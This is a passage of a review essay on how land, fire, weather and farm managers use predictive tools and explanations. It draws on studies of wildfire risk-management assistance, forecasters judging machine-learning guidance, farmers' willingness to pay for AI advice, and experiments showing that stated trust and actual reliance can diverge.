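She often learns it from fire analysts and strategic operational planners, specialists on the incident management team who interpret the maps and relate them to the strategy. On these fires, the explanation is usually a conversation that can cover the day's weather or a blocked road as well as the model.

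*Strategic wildfire response decision support and the risk management assistance program* (Calkin, O'Connor and colleagues, 2021) is the developers' own history of RMA, with examples. The examples show how managers can use the tools, but not how often the tools improve a decision.

### Sixteen line officers

For *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts* (2021), Schultz, Miller and colleagues contacted every line officer who had received help from the travelling teams in 2017 and 2018. In the summer of 2019 they interviewed 16 of them by telephone, for 30 to 75 minutes each. These officers represented about half of the 27 fires the teams had visited. The researchers do not report how many officers declined.

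Most of the officers said RMA had supported their decisions, but not that it had changed them. They valued the discussion of what was at risk, and about half valued the experienced colleagues who came with the team. One called the team's presence an "insurance policy" that would help when people in Washington asked questions about an expensive fire. About half also found the analyses useful for explaining their reasoning to local partners, such as county officials and tribal representatives.

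Timing was one reason the advice had so little effect. A few officers had already recorded a strategy when the team arrived, and found it hard to change because their agency was committed to it. Some felt second-guessed. The same map might have had more influence if it had arrived two days earlier, even if it were no more accurate or better explained.

Fear of blame was another obstacle. One officer said that people accept it as part of the job if a firefighter is hurt while putting a fire out, but blame the officer if he or she has pulled crews back to a ridge and somebody is hurt there. Suppose that, after seeing a map, a commander believes a distant ridge has an 80 per cent chance of holding the fire, up from her earlier estimate of 60. She may still attack the fire directly if she expects colleagues to blame her for a failure at the ridge but not for one near the flames, and a clearer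 explanation of the 80 per cent would not remove that pressure.

Some officers rejected analyses that seemed wrong to them, in one case because the evacuation data did not reflect current conditions. Rejecting advice for that reason may well be appropriate reliance, and a developer would be wrong to count it as resistance to technology.

About half the officers said they were more comfortable with RMA if they had known about it before the season or knew somebody on the team. Schultz and colleagues suggest that managers will need to talk with scientists outside emergencies to understand the machine-learning outputs. Their interviews make this plausible, but they did not compare officers who had done so to those who had not.

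### Trust in the map and in the analyst

Beeton and colleagues studied the dashboard after the travelling teams had gone. In March and April 2022 they surveyed fire analysts, line officers, fire directors and incident management teams about the 2021 season. They received 94 usable responses, 58 of them complete, covering 69 fires. They could not calculate a response rate because they sent the survey through mailing lists and nobody had a record of all RMA users. They also interviewed 14 people who had worked on fires in 2022, six on the Bear Trap Fire in New Mexico and eight on the Cedar Creek Fire in Oregon.

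Most survey respondents agreed that the tools were accurate, relevant and easy to interpret, and just over half had used them to frame the formal decision about a fire. But Beeton and colleagues think their sample overrepresented early adopters, so these figures probably overstate how much fire managers in general approve of the tools. The researchers also developed the survey with RMA's leaders, which helped them ask about the right tools and reach users but meant that the evaluation was not independent.

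Respondents said they trusted the tools more after seeing that the final edges of fires matched the maps. This is a better basis for trust than an attractive display, but a manager who remembers only the successes will trust the maps too much. The maps can also affect where fires stop, and therefore how accurate they appear, because crews may work harder at a ridge they believe will hold.

A team's use of the maps depended partly on its leaders. One team member said that if the incident commander, the operations chief and the safety officer were all sceptical, the team would not use the products. An experiment that gives one person a chart and records one answer cannot detect this influence, because on a team the person who understands the chart may have no say in the decision.

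In an interview study that Rapp and others published in 2020, line officers and incident teams trusted fire behaviour models more when they trusted, or personally knew, the specialist who ran them (described in Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026, *Wildfire decision support tools*, a review of research on users). This trust can improve decisions if the specialist knows when the model is likely to fail and says so. It can also lead managers to accept a poor prediction from someone they like.

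Some respondents looked for new tools because recent fires had behaved unlike anything they knew, but others said that people under stress return to familiar methods. Neither reaction is clearly wrong, because a commander's experience and a model trained on past fires may both be poor guides to an unprecedented fire.

Respondents wanted tools that used current and forecast weather, and one interviewee wanted a measure of the long-term risk of putting out every fire. They also recommended more training, clearer direction from leaders and money for analysts. Managers seem to have wanted better information and someone to interpret it. Beeton and colleagues do not list a chart of the model's inputs among the recommendations.

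### Choosing, confirming and documenting

Rapp and colleagues distinguish between using a tool for a decision and using it for other purposes. A tool contributes to a decision if it helps people define their objectives, think of possible actions or compare the consequences. Other purposes include confirming what people already believe, explaining a strategy to the public and documenting a decision.

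A count of users cannot show whether people used a tool to choose, confirm or document a decision. Suppose a commander decides at noon to hold a fire at a road. She might open the control-location map at eleven to compare the road with two ridges, at one o'clock to check whether it supports her decision, or at six to copy it into the official record. The website's log would show one visit in each case.

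Confirmation can still be useful if a map that contradicted her plan would lead her to send a scout to the road or reconsider the ridges. In that case she has tested her plan, even if the map matches it and she changes nothing. If she would dismiss the map instead, checking it only makes her more confident. Rapp and colleagues warn that greater confidence may have nothing to do with better decisions, and that looking for confirmation can become a way to justify a choice already made.

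For fires that outgrow the first response, managers must complete a decision in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), which combines fire models with a written account of the strategy. According to an interview study by Noble and Paveglio, cited by Rapp and colleagues, managers used WFDSS most often to justify and document decisions they had already made. Its results came too late, so managers had relied on experience instead. The presence of a map in this official record therefore does not prove that the map influenced the decision.

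Rapp and colleagues reviewed 13 journal articles and 14 reports, nearly all of them about the United States. None directly tested whether a tool improved decision quality, which the reviewers define as how well a choice fits the decision-maker's stated priorities. By that definition, a commander who ranks crew safety above timber could choose well even when relying on a badly wrong map.

The 27 publications also contain fewer than 27 independent sets of evidence. For example, they include reports on the Bear Trap and Cedar Creek fires as well as the article by Beeton and colleagues, which covers interviews about the same two fires. Some of the publications reporting that RMA confirmed decisions therefore rely on the same interviewees.

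### The Bear Trap Fire

The Bear Trap Fire began on 1 May 2022 in the Cibola National Forest in New Mexico and burned 38,225 acres, or about 155 square kilometres. Managers first tried to put it out quickly, but the weather was dry and windy and they had too few crews. They switched to an indirect strategy and prepared to stop the fire further away, along roads, ridges and the edges of old burns. Local managers had already marked many of these places as POD boundaries before the fire.

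The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute's *Use of Risk Management Assistance on the 2022 Bear Trap Fire* reports that local staff consulted the dashboard's maps of control locations, suppression difficulty, dead trees and evacuation times. When a larger incident management team took over, the maps helped its members learn the landscape quickly. The team's main user was its fire analyst and operational planner, and others used the maps to explain the strategy to line officers and the public.

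Managers reported that the tools did not change their actions. They used the tools to confirm the course they had chosen, to support the justification they wrote in WFDSS, and to decide whether to check conditions on the ground. But sending someone to inspect a ridge is also a decision. A manager may say that the map changed nothing because the final line stayed the same, even though she used the map to choose which part of the line to inspect.

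The report's opening summary makes the stronger claim that the tools reduced wasted effort by directing crews to the places most likely to contain the fire. If managers would have sent the crews to the same places anyway, the tools cannot have saved much effort this way. They may have saved planning time, or prevented some wasted work that the interviewees did not count as a changed action, but the report gives no comparison that could establish either.

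Much of the fire's final edge matched the POD boundaries, which is encouraging evidence about the boundaries but weaker evidence about the dashboard. Parts of the fire stopped at areas that had burned in 1994, 2010 and 2016, where experienced managers might have expected it to stop. Few homes or other assets were at risk, and local people accepted fire on the landscape, so managers also had unusual freedom to choose a distant line.

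The machine-learning map could have influenced decisions before the fire, because staff normally consult it when they draw POD boundaries, months or years earlier. If the map led staff at a workshop to move a boundary from one ridge to another, the commander who later used that boundary would be following the model without opening the dashboard. Researchers would miss this influence if they asked only about the fire, but they could look for it by comparing the boundaries that local staff draw before and after they see the map.

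### Weather forecasters and an unfamiliar model

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, asked forecasters at the US National Weather Service (NWS) what they would want to know about a new model. They interviewed 16 forecasters, each from a different office, with a median of 16 years at the agency. Nine examined a neural network that predicted storm type, and seven examined a random forest that predicted large hail. Both models were prototypes that the forecasters had never used.

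Before the interview, each forecaster rated 20 features of a forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning about the tool and once for using it at work. At least half considered seven features essential in both situations:

- comparing the predictions with observations;
- knowing how the model fails;
- knowing how accurate it is;
- knowing how its accuracy compares with that of other tools;
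- interacting with the output;
- seeing the inputs behind a particular output;
- knowing which input variables the model uses.

The list of 20 also included the weight of each input and a ranking or heat map of the most important information, as in a SHAP chart. Cains and colleagues do not list either among the features that at least half the forecasters considered essential. Most forecasters considered it essential to examine a model's predictions for past cases while learning about it, and they also wanted to know why it worked or failed. Overall, they gave higher priority to a model's record and limits than to a breakdown of each prediction.

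During the interview, the forecasters read about six attributes of their model and said whether each raised or lowered its trustworthiness.

| Information | Lowered trust | No effect | Raised trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Training (14 answers reported) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Accuracy in past tests | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Developers | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Interactive output (storm type only) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
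| Input variables (hail only) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Use with a different weather model (storm type only) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison with an official forecast (hail only) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Information about accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and exploring the output raised it for all nine who had the chance. Information about the technique raised trust almost as often. Everyone who examined the same model saw the same test results, so the interviews cannot show whether poor results would have lowered trust. The counts show that forecasters welcome information, but they don't show that each item made their trust better calibrated.

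Their comments help explain the preference for a track record. Several said they needed to use a model repeatedly, in their own area, before they believed it. One described building a mental library of which models do well in which weather. Another said a model that performed well would not need to be explained. But a third distrusted black boxes and wanted both to understand a model and to see it in action.

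The best time for an explanation also varied. One forecaster wanted to learn before the storm season, not on the day of a dangerous storm, how the model produced its probabilities. Another saw the model predict a supercell (a rotating storm that can be especially dangerous) in an unexpected place and wanted to check the inputs there. An explanation that day would be useful, because the forecaster could compare the inputs with other weather data.

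Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined these 16 interviews with 13 about models of coastal fog, so the 29 interviews do not independently confirm the findings from the first 16. The researchers randomly assigned 17 forecasters to materials that called the model AI or machine learning and 12 to materials that called it new guidance. The AI or machine-learning label did not lower forecasters' opinions, and it made some more enthusiastic. This is some evidence against a general aversion to AI, but the groups were small, and some forecasters in the "new guidance" group recognised the technique as AI.

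Some forecasters worried that AI would replace them. Others cared little how developers had built a product as long as it was accurate and helped them do their job.

Weather forecasters, much like the Swiss avalanche forecasters, are technical experts who compare models every working day. They resemble the analyst on a fire more than the line officer the analyst advises, who may see only a few large fires a year and may not have learned where a model tends to err. The forecasters' wish to explore inputs and test results may therefore be a good guide to what analysts need, but not to what a ranger, farmer or reservoir operator would use.

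### How far to believe users' accounts

Interviews are good for finding causes that researchers did not think to vary. Testing a SHAP chart on volunteers would not reveal that an official received the advice after she had already committed to a decision, or that she feared blame for one kind of failure but not another. Once interviewees have described such factors, researchers can build them into an experiment.

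Interviews are less good at measuring how much a tool influenced a decision. Schultz and colleagues' interviewees had difficulty remembering details of fires more than a year earlier, and a manager may forget that she saw a tool's map before she settled on a plan. Rapp and colleagues report that some fire managers believe a good manager does not need such tools, which would give people a reason to play down the tools' influence. Managers who like a tool may instead exaggerate its influence.

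Even accurate accounts from a small sample can miss rare but important effects. Suppose RMA changed the main strategy on one fire in 20, and each of 16 officers described a different fire. The chance that none of them had a changed strategy to report would be

$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44.$$

The interviews would therefore be quite likely to miss an effect of that size. If RMA changed one strategy in five, the chance of missing the effect would be only about 3 per cent. If the officers remembered correctly, their answers are good evidence that the travelling teams did not often change the main decision, but they cannot rule out an occasional change that kept a crew out of danger.

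None of these studies compared the fire lines managers chose with those they would have chosen without the map, or checked which would have held the fire with less risk to crews.

Rapp and colleagues suggest an existing setting for such a test, a US course for senior incident managers in which five to eight teams often work through identical simulated fires at the same time. Researchers could give half the teams a control-location map and the other half the same map with an explanation, and ask every team for a plan before and after seeing the map. A single course would provide only a few teams in each group, so researchers would need to combine results from many courses. The fires would be simulated, but experienced professionals would make the decisions in teams, with a leader who could overrule the analyst.

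## Surveys of stated trust, and how they compare with behaviour

Interviews with 16 line officers can show why a map did not change a fire plan, but not how common each reason is. Surveys reach hundreds of managers, and researchers can build an experiment into a survey by randomly varying what each person reads. Their weakness is that respondents do not have to act on their answers. A farmer who says she would pay for a tool may never buy it, and if she does, she may still ignore its advice.

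### What German farmers would pay for fungicide advice

In autumn 2024, economists at the University of Bonn asked a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers how they valued spraying advice from a human adviser and from an AI tool. Wheat growers lose part of the crop if they spray fungicide too late, and they waste money and harm wildlife if they spray needlessly. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, and the team's earlier conference paper, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025), describes the design.

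The researchers told the farmers that the adviser and the tool needed the same data and took the same time. Each farmer then saw a past success rate of 85, 90 or 95 per cent for both. Success meant that following the recommendation exactly had improved the economic result compared with the farmer's previous management. The farmers used a slider, which started at zero, to state how much they would pay for each. They did this three times with different success rates, and the researchers analysed the difference between the two amounts.

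Most farmers valued the AI tool as highly as the adviser only if it performed 11 to 30 per cent better. If both performed equally well, the tool had to be 21 to 56 per cent cheaper.

To see where such a figure comes from, let *P* be the tool's success rate minus the adviser's, and *W* the extra amount a farmer would pay for the tool. If *W* rises steadily with *P*, then

$$W = a + bP,$$

and she values the two equally when *P* = −*a*/*b*. A farmer who would pay €20 less for the tool at equal performance, and €1 more for each percentage point of better performance, would need a 20-point advantage. (These amounts are invented.)

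But the largest advantage any farmer saw was 10 points, or about 12 per cent in relative terms. Nearly all of the range from 11 to 30 per cent therefore assumes that farmers would respond to larger advantages as they did to small ones. A tool may also be unable to achieve an advantage that large. If an adviser succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a perfect tool is only 11 per cent better. The result is good evidence that farmers preferred a person, but developers should not treat it as a performance target.

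Massfeller and colleagues call this preference a cognitive bias, and it fits the definition of algorithm aversion if the farmers believed the success rates. But the farmers had some reason to doubt those rates, since most reported good or excellent experiences with their adviser over the past five years and rather bad ones with older, non-AI software. A farmer may also doubt that a tool's average success rate applies to her own fields.

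The researchers also measured farmers' anxiety about AI, partly with 16 statements. In their preliminary results, more anxious farmers would pay less for the tool at the same performance (coefficient −0.35, with a 90 per cent credible interval from −0.40 to −0.31). The effect of anxiety on their intention to use such a tool was less certain (−0.56, from −1.03 to 0.00). The statistical model also used the payment answers to estimate anxiety, so the first coefficient is not independent evidence that anxiety explains those answers.

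Massfeller and colleagues suggest that a lack of transparency contributes to the aversion. They did not vary whether the tool explained its recommendations, so the survey cannot show whether an explanation would have narrowed the gap. An explanation might do little about other causes they discuss, such as farmers' loyalty to an adviser or disapproval from other farmers.

The payments were hypothetical, and the survey concerned whether farmers would adopt a tool, not how they would use it. A farmer who would pay only €50 for a subscription might still follow every recommendation.

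### Control over data, and responsibility for mistakes

Crop advisers influence which tools farmers use, and they have professional reasons to be wary of software that does part of their job. More than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America took part in a discrete-choice experiment run by a Virginia Tech-led team that included University of Vermont researchers, according to a summary from the University of Vermont. Participants in this kind of experiment choose between hypothetical products, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. If advisers were evenly split between two tools, one $300 cheaper and the other 10 points more accurate, the researchers would conclude that 10 points of accuracy were worth about $300 to the advisers.

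The tools varied in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they required and who owned the data. Cost and control over data were among the strongest influences on advisers' choices. Advisers also preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over extremely accurate tools that required a lot of data from the farm.

The university describes some of these findings as being about transparency, but they mainly concern data ownership and the adviser's control over the tool. The features that varied did not include an explanation of each recommendation. A developer who reads that advisers want transparency and adds a SHAP chart might therefore miss their main concern, which could be a contract that gives the software company exclusive ownership of a farm's records.

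Advisers also wanted to adjust tools to local conditions, edit the recommendations and verify them in the field. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can check. An adviser who can look for the predicted disease in the field may have less need to know how the model predicted it.

*Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of forestry professionals towards artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports interviews with government and industry employees, researchers, educators and students. Many thought AI could improve efficiency and analysis, but concern about accountability for its decisions was widespread. An explanation could help a forester document why she followed a recommendation to thin a stand of trees, but it would not settle whether she, her agency or the developer was responsible if a storm then flattened the stand.

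### Findings that managers already believe

Managers may also judge information by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Rapp, Nelson and Bruskotter (2025) tested this in *Effects of long-term ecological research and cognitive biases* by surveying state and federal land managers in Oregon and Washington. Their survey was about scientific studies, not algorithms, but a model's recommendation can also contradict a manager's beliefs.

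Of the 494 managers in the sample, about 355 gave usable answers on each of three practices. These were salvage logging (removing burned timber after a fire), thinning mature forest to varying densities, and moving native plants from hotter, drier areas to prepare for climate change. The researchers first asked what managers thought of each practice, then described hypothetical studies of it. They randomly varied whether the studies were long or short (10 years or 2, for example) and whether they found that the practice worked.

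Managers rated how useful the findings were for their job. They also rated how sound it was to argue from a study to an action, such as "we should immediately begin translocating drought-adapted trees in my landscape". The researchers counted a finding as confirming if it matched the manager's earlier opinion.

The table shows by how many points, on a five-point scale, managers rated confirming findings above contrary ones. The columns for long studies combine two coefficients from the published regressions.

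| Practice | Usefulness, short studies | Usefulness, long studies | Soundness, short studies | Soundness, long studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvage logging | +0.64 | +0.35 | +0.61 | +0.67 |
| Thinning | +0.55 | +0.16 | +1.17 | +0.42 |
| Moving plants | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.57 | +0.49 |

When studies were short, managers' preference for findings that confirmed their beliefs was statistically significant on every measure except the usefulness of findings about moving plants. Managers were more divided on that practice, and Rapp and colleagues suggest that many had no strong belief to protect. A longer study, which might be harder to dismiss, significantly reduced the preference in only one of six comparisons, the soundness of arguments about thinning.

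Some of this apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for good news, and the regressions do not separate the two. For example, 79 per cent of the managers favoured thinning, so most of the findings that confirmed a manager's view of it were also findings that it worked. It is also reasonable to want stronger evidence from a study that contradicts long experience, and the median respondent had worked in the field for 19 years.

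Managers resisted changing their practice whichever argument they read. Of their 840 written comments, 79 per cent contained at least one objection. Objections appeared in 70 per cent of comments even when the argument agreed with the manager's opinion, and in 86 per cent when it did not. The most common objections were that other factors affect the decision (27 per cent), that the argument lacked local context (16 per cent) and that the study was too short (12 per cent).

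These are mostly good objections. A single study of tree growth is a poor reason to start replanting immediately, since the manager must also consider budgets, the law and what the public wants from the forest. A model's recommendation would face the same objections, and an explanation of its inputs would answer only some of them. The explanation might show that the model had used local soil data, but not that the agency could afford the seedlings.

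### Ten users of a price forecast

In *Visually Explaining Uncertain Price Predictions in Agrifood*, Ooge and Verbert (2022) built a prototype that predicted prices and displayed the uncertainty, and tested it with 10 people from different parts of the food and farming industry. They used interviews and questionnaires to study its usability, its usefulness, how well people understood the model and how much they trusted it. They concluded that usability, usefulness and understanding of the model can affect appropriate trust, and that perceptions varied with people's experience of predictive modelling.

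Ten people are enough to find many of a display's faults. If a confusing label would mislead one user in five, the chance that at least one of 10 testers would stumble over it is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Ten ratings are much weaker evidence of how much users in general trust a tool. Suppose the average is 5 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.9 to 6.1, so typical users might be neutral or enthusiastic. Correlations are even less certain. If understanding and trust correlated at 0.5 among 10 people, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

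To show whether the trust was appropriate, Ooge and Verbert would have needed to compare people's trust or choices when the price predictions were good and when they were poor. More testers would only make the average more precise.

### Trust and reliance in the same people

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes self-reported trust from "observed trust", its term for reliance measured by how often people agree with the model. A finding that explanations increase trust may therefore refer to either, and one can rise while the other falls.

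In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a 2024 conference paper, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people recruited online to run an imaginary bakery and decide each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, 516 of them made their own estimate, saw a recommendation from an algorithm that learned from earlier sales, and then either kept their own figure or adopted the algorithm's. Demand stayed between 450 and 550 loaves a day for about half of the participants and ranged from 50 to 950 for the rest.

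Participants who faced erratic demand adopted 48.3 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who faced steady demand. Yet they reported less trust in the algorithm at the end, with an average rating of 3.82 out of 7, compared with 4.82.

When demand is erratic, even the best order will usually leave the shop with too much or too little bread, so the algorithm looks bad. But the participants' own guesses were worse. Those with erratic demand could have earned about 27 per cent more by following every recommendation, compared with 3 per cent for those with steady demand. People therefore relied more on the algorithm where it was more valuable, even though they rated their trust in it lower there. They still relied on it too little. A manager may likewise follow a flood forecast that she rates poorly for often being wrong, because she has nothing better.

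Altintas and colleagues also varied what participants learned about the algorithm.

| Information about the algorithm | Recommendations adopted | Trust at the end, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it recommends what it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates a recommendation, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total profit beside the participant's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

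The fullest explanation produced the lowest reliance and the second-highest trust. Compared with general information, the fall in reliance was statistically significant, but the rise in trust was significant only when the researchers controlled for how often people had used the advice. The researchers concluded from participants' comments that seeing the calculation had made people think they could do it better themselves, but only 8.5 per cent of all participants earned more than the algorithm.

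Showing the algorithm's profit raised trust by about 0.7 points but did not significantly change reliance. Most participants who saw the profit joined the study four months after the others, so this comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

Participants who trusted AI more also relied on it more, but the relationship was stronger when the researchers measured trust after the experiment than before it. Each extra point of trust in business AI beforehand was associated with only 3.3 percentage points more use of the advice. Afterwards, participants who had adopted every recommendation rated the algorithm about 3 points higher than those who had adopted none, other things being equal. In standard deviations, the first relationship is about 0.16 and the second about 0.48. Initial trust therefore predicted reliance poorly, perhaps partly because the first question was about AI in general.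 The later ratings may reflect what people had already done with the tool.

Altintas and colleagues also describe a forecasting experiment that Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal published in 2013 as *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*. Participants said they trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, but this did not necessarily lead them to move their own forecasts towards its advice.

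This can happen because the weight of advice depends on people's confidence in their own estimate as well as in the advice. Suppose an operator believes her own estimate is three times as precise as a forecast, and so gives the forecast a weight of 1/4. An explanation that doubles her confidence in the forecast raises the weight to 2/5. But if she also learns something about the river from it that doubles her confidence in her own estimate, the weight stays at 1/4. She could then honestly report more trust in the forecast without moving any closer to it. If her confidence in her own estimate grew faster than her confidence in the forecast, as may have happened in the bakery, she would rely on the forecast less even though she trusted it more.

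Reliance can also increase when trust does not. Lammert and Richter (2024), in *Humans in XAI*, report an experiment in which 742 people chose between lotteries with advice from a computer character called Floka. One group received no explanation, and the others received a transparent, guided, emotional or authoritarian one. People relied on the advice more with the guided explanation than with the transparent one. Explanations could raise reliance without raising trust above the level in the no-explanation group, but in some comparisons people relied more on advice that came without an explanation.

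Many newer experiments still measure only stated trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that helps people optimise a task, explanations as rules, pictures or text all raised scores on a trust questionnaire. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) concludes that the form of an explanation plays "a decisive role in shaping user trust", but lists its reliance on self-reported trust as a limitation and suggests adding behavioural measures. Given the results of the bakery experiment, a higher questionnaire score is weak evidence that people will follow advice more often, and weaker evidence that they will follow it in the right cases.

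### A claim about farmers, and its source

*Scale, trust, and the digital divide* (Bhattarai, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 papers on AI in agriculture, states that explainability "significantly increases farmers' trust in AI and ML technologies" and that this makes the technologies more effective. It does not say how large the increase in trust is, and its only citation for the claim is a six-page conference paper, *Configurations of human-AI work in agriculture* (Hüllmann, Precht and Wübbe, 2023).

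Hüllmann and colleagues aimed to study how farm workers and intelligent systems interact, especially when making decisions, with an emphasis on the adoption and use of the technology. This aim does not suggest that they compared trust with and without explanations, which they would normally have to do to find a significant increase in trust. Elsewhere in the review, Bhattarai and colleagues cite the same paper for farmers' doubts about profitability, a lack of statistical skills among workers and equipment manufacturers, and models whose performance varied between fields and seasons. These findings help explain why farmers hesitate to adopt AI, but they do not show that explanations increase trust.

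*Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025) notes that efforts to explain agricultural AI have mostly focused on developers and researchers, with little involvement from farmers. In one example, the developers of a yield-estimation system added explanations but did not include farmers when they validated it. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) also finds a lack of research involving farmers. The claim may still be true, but it remains a hypothesis until it is tested on farmers.

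The review's figure of "Low trust (66%)" means that 25 of the 38 papers mentioned farmers' hesitation about AI, not that two thirds of farmers distrust it. One researcher classified the papers. Only 10 of the 38 raised a lack of explainability as a problem, while 21 raised the control and use of farm data.

The review also includes a study of European farmers in which those who already used decision support systems, or had attended demonstrations, trusted the systems more. As in the bakery, experience may have increased their trust, or more trusting farmers may have been more likely to try the systems.

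### Why trust and reliance separate

In a hypothetical survey of 100 reservoir operators, a new explanation raises the number who trust a forecast from 50 to 70. Of the 20 newly convinced operators, 8 must follow release rules that do not use the forecast, 3 lack the time to rework their release plans, and 2 fear blame if they release water for a flood that never comes. The other 7 could act on the forecast, but 5 of them had already planned the release it recommends, so the explanation changes only 2 operators' decisions.

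Where a rule requires managers to use the official forecast, a survey of trust may underestimate the forecast's influence. An agency that wants different releases has to change the rule, and a better explanation may help only by persuading the people who write the rule.

Liability affects managers differently depending on whom people blame. The line officer who feared blame for pulling crews back had a reason to reject a map she believed. Another manager may doubt the advice but follow it anyway, because "the model recommended it" is an acceptable defence. It is therefore hard to predict reliance from the foresters' concern about accountability, which could make them more cautious about AI or more careful to record that they followed it.

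A heavy workload can also either reduce or increase reliance on a tool. A busy manager may never open a tool she likes, or may accept its recommendation because checking it would take an hour. In both cases, an explanation gives her more to read. The crop advisers' preference for simple tools over more accurate ones suggests that this extra reading matters, at least when people choose a tool.

Farming offers the clearest examples of cost causing behaviour to differ from trust. A grower may believe a fertiliser recommendation but lack the money to follow it, which may be why the poorer households in the Nigerian trial did not clearly buy more. German farmers' answers about price also suggest that some would choose a tool over an adviser they trusted more if the tool were cheap enough.

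Habit is harder to detect because people may not notice it. An operator who has waited for measured inflows for 20 years may sincerely rate a forecast 6 out of 7 and still wait. If asked how she would use the forecast, she would probably give an equally optimistic answer, but her past water releases might reveal the habit.

Advice that matches an existing plan can increase trust without changing the decision. The fire managers who trusted their maps often used them to confirm a strategy. Altintas and colleagues describe a field experiment at a retail company that was replacing a simple, interpretable model for reordering stock with an uninterpretable neural network. The company's managers, who were making real decisions, followed the neural network's recommendations more often. In interviews, they said they had used the interpretable model's information to confirm what they already thought,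 which made them less likely to accept its recommendations. The two models differed in more than interpretability, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an explanation.
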